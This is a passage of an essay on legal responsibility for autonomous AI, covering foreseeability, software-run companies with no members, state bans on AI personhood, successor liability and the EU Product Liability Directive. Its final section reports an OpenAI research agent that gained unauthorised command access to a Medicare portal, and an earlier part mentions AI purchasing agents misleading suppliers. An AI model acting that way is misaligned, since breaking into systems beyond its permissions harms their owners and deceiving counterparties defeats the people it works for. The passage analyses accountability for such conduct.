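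That exception covers many cases. The handbook chapter compares people who deploy AI to a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist. She had no control of the car during the seizure, but she chose to take the risk. To be responsible, someone who deploys an AI system only has to foresee the kind of accident that might happen, not the particular one. A café owner who knows that AI purchasing agents sometimes mislead suppliers is responsible if hers does. There may still be a gap in responsibility, according to the chapter, when nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

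List agrees that the people who operate, authorise or design an AI system can be responsible for what it does, but he doubts that their combined responsibility is always sufficient. He compares them to parents, who shape their children but normally don't answer for what those children do as adults. The comparison understates the responsibility of an AI system's owners, because they have far more control over it than parents have over an adult child. They can read or rewrite its memory, switch it off and keep what it earns.

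He also argues that an AI system could be responsible if it met the same three conditions as a company, although he does not claim that any system meets them. It would then be hard to say which system we were blaming. If one branch's assistant misled a supplier, deleting that running copy would leave its notes and weights for other copies to use. The handbook chapter adds that holding something responsible is pointless if praise or punishment cannot affect it, which it takes to be true of today's AI.

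List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system met the conditions or a legal representative took full responsibility for it, backed if necessary by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer responsibility can fill a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This second objection applies better to blame than to compensation, because an insurer can pay for damage without having done anything wrong. List also suggests strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for harm even if nobody was careless.

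The handbook chapter goes further and argues that a gap in responsibility might not matter much. Engineers can often stop an AI system from repeating a mistake without punishing anybody, and a funeral can honour a victim even if nobody is to blame. But neither of these would repay a supplier who had lost money.

When people breed AI systems, somebody can usually answer for each new version. A developer that publishes a model, a software firm that retrains it and a café that copies it have all made choices they can be asked to justify. If escaped systems bred without anybody choosing which ones spread, the last person to have made a choice would be whoever released the ancestor or let it escape. That person might fairly answer for the first few generations, just as someone who abandons a pregnant dog might answer for her puppies. After hundreds of generations of inherited changes, the systems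 could cause a kind of harm that nobody had foreseen. A responsibility gap is most plausible in that case, though the first release might still have been reckless.

### Companies with no members

Courts usually avoid these puzzles by identifying a legal person that can be sued, such as a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software could therefore gain many of the powers of a legal person by running a company.

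Bayern's argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business whose owners are called members. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) reasons that an LLC's operating agreement, which sets out how the company makes decisions, can require it to do whatever a program's output indicates. A founder could set up such a company and then resign, leaving it with no members. The company could still own property and sign contracts. In *In the Company of Robots*, Bayern (2021) says the technique works under existing law, however simple the software is.

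One objection to a software-run LLC with no members is that the model law many states follow dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and it is debatable whether an operating agreement can override this. Bayern answers on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that one cooperative person would be enough. She could be the only member, let the software decide everything and perhaps sign a contract not to interfere. This arrangement makes a software-run company easier to create, but it also gives a court somebody to question, and she may be responsible for what she set in motion.

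*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) treats companies run by software as a threat. American states compete to register companies, partly because they earn fees from it, and a company can easily move its registration. If Idaho banned companies run by software, they could register in a state that did not. LoPucki also argues that American governments cannot tell who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring most small companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

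Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that ordinary corporations already behave in many of the ways LoPucki fears. That is true, but courts can fine or imprison their directors. A better objection is that a company which moves its registration may have to leave its business where it was. If a café re-registers in another state, its premises stay where they are, so local courts can still apply local law to a customer's injury and seize the café's property. LoPucki's worry is therefore most serious for companies that exist only online, with rented servers and money they can move in minutes.

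### States that bar AI from legal personhood

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law took effect on 1 May 2024.

It is less clear whether Tennessee's bill has become law. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the state's Senate passed it 26 to 6, the House passed it 93 to 2, and it went to the governor on 15 April. The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts it among four that have passed. It has probably become law, since a Tennessee bill does so unless the governor vetoes it in time. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and others were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June.

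*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists several motives for these bills, including religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep people accountable. The laws could help keep people accountable by stopping a developer from telling a court to sue its AI agent instead. The legal personhood that Utah's law denies to AI systems includes obligations as well as rights, so Utah courts could not order an AI system to pay for anything in its own name.

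None of this obviously stops Bayern's technique, in which the legal person is the company rather than the software. Idaho's statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, forbids granting personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, but protects the status of companies that Idaho recognised before July 2022. It doesn't restrict who or what may control a company. A state that wanted to prevent software-run companies would have to require a human member or manager, and then check that this person had a real role in the company.

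### A firm that copies itself and dissolves

A company run by AI agents could cheat a supplier, copy itself and close. For example, the agents running a Delaware café company might cheat a dairy out of $200,000. The owner could then copy the agents and their notes to three new companies, give each $50,000, pay herself the original company's remaining $20,000 and dissolve it.

The dairy can still sue, because a dissolved Delaware company remains open to lawsuits for at least three years. The original company has no money left, but the owner may have to return the $20,000 she took when it closed. A court can also usually reverse gifts that left a company unable to pay its debts, so the dairy could recover $150,000 from the new companies. It could seek the remaining $30,000 from the owner personally if she took part in the fraud, or from the new companies under successor liability.

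A company that buys another's assets normally does not take on its debts. American courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, if the deal was really a merger, if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or if the purpose was to escape the debts. To decide whether one company continues another, they look mainly at whether the owners and managers are the same and whether the old company has disappeared. The café owner might argue that three companies cannot all continue one, but that argument would not help her much if she had created them to avoid paying the dairy.

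Copying and continuation come apart if we change the facts.

| What happens | Resemblance to the old company | Is the new company likely to owe the old debts? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner copies the agents to a new company and closes the old one | Strong | Yes |
| Unrelated investors buy copies of the agents at a fair price | Strong | No |
| The owner moves the money and lease to a new company but uses different agents | Weak | Yes |
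| The old company copies itself and stays open | Strong | No, but the old company still owes them |

Heredity helps us predict how a new company will behave, whereas successor liability is meant to stop owners from keeping a company's money while abandoning its debts. A new company may therefore inherit its predecessor's behavior without owing its debts.

Some courts have come closer to treating liability as hereditary. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a ladder made by a company that had sold its factory, name and goodwill and then dissolved. The buyer had different owners but made the same ladders under the same name. The Supreme Court of California held that the buyer could be liable for the old ladder. Many other states have rejected this rule. It also covers only defective products, so it would not help the dairy.

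Inherited traits matter more for what the new companies do next. If their agents cheat another dairy, those companies are liable for their own conduct. An owner who knew about the first fraud could hardly claim that the second was unforeseeable. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose could help prove where the agents came from.

If the original company had no members, there would be no owner to pursue. Its copies might have raised their own money, so a court would have no gifts to reverse. The dairy could still look for the people who designed the company or profited from it, but it would be better protected if the company had been required to have insurance before opening, because the policy could pay even after the company had dissolved.

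### The EU and Illinois at the end of 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

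The Directive also answers part of Matthias's argument. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that still controls a product's software cannot escape liability just because the defect appeared after the sale. However, the executive on the 34th floor could not claim for a missed meeting, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses. The dairy could not claim either, both for that reason and because it is a business rather than a person.

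The Directive's most important rule for lineages of AI systems is that a business takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A firm that retrains a model and sells the result might therefore be liable for it. People who share free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds that software into its own product is not. If every liable business has gone bankrupt or ceased to exist, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through special schemes.

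Illinois's law for large AI developers relies on audits. An audit may reveal a danger before anyone is harmed, or a failure that its victims would never have noticed, but it does not compensate anybody. Audits work best while there is a developer to audit, so the law would do little about thousands of small companies running copies of a model that somebody else published.

### The Medicare portal

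In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from emails and messages the government released in November. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of some program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

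OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an email address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. The Australian government took another eight days to tell the prime minister's office.

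On 6 October, a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had waited to tell the affected organisations because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have told them much sooner.

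OpenAI was clearly the responsible party, because it had built the agent, set its task and run it without the usual safeguards. One could argue about whether the company should have foreseen the breach, but it has no such excuse for the four weeks it took to report the breach after documenting it, because people made the decisions that caused the delay.

A company can answer to a committee without being legally liable. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the government was still considering whether the agent's actions had broken Australian law. Rules like the EU's would probably not have helped, because nobody is known to have suffered an injury or lost private data. A duty to report incidents would have been more useful, since the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, as Kwon agreed. The government is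 considering such a duty, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

OpenAI has since started monitoring its training runs in real time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the monitoring allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Such disclosure still depends on the developer watching its agents and choosing to report what it finds. If the agent had belonged to a company with no members, the inquiry would have had no executive to question and might have had to start with whoever rented the company its servers.
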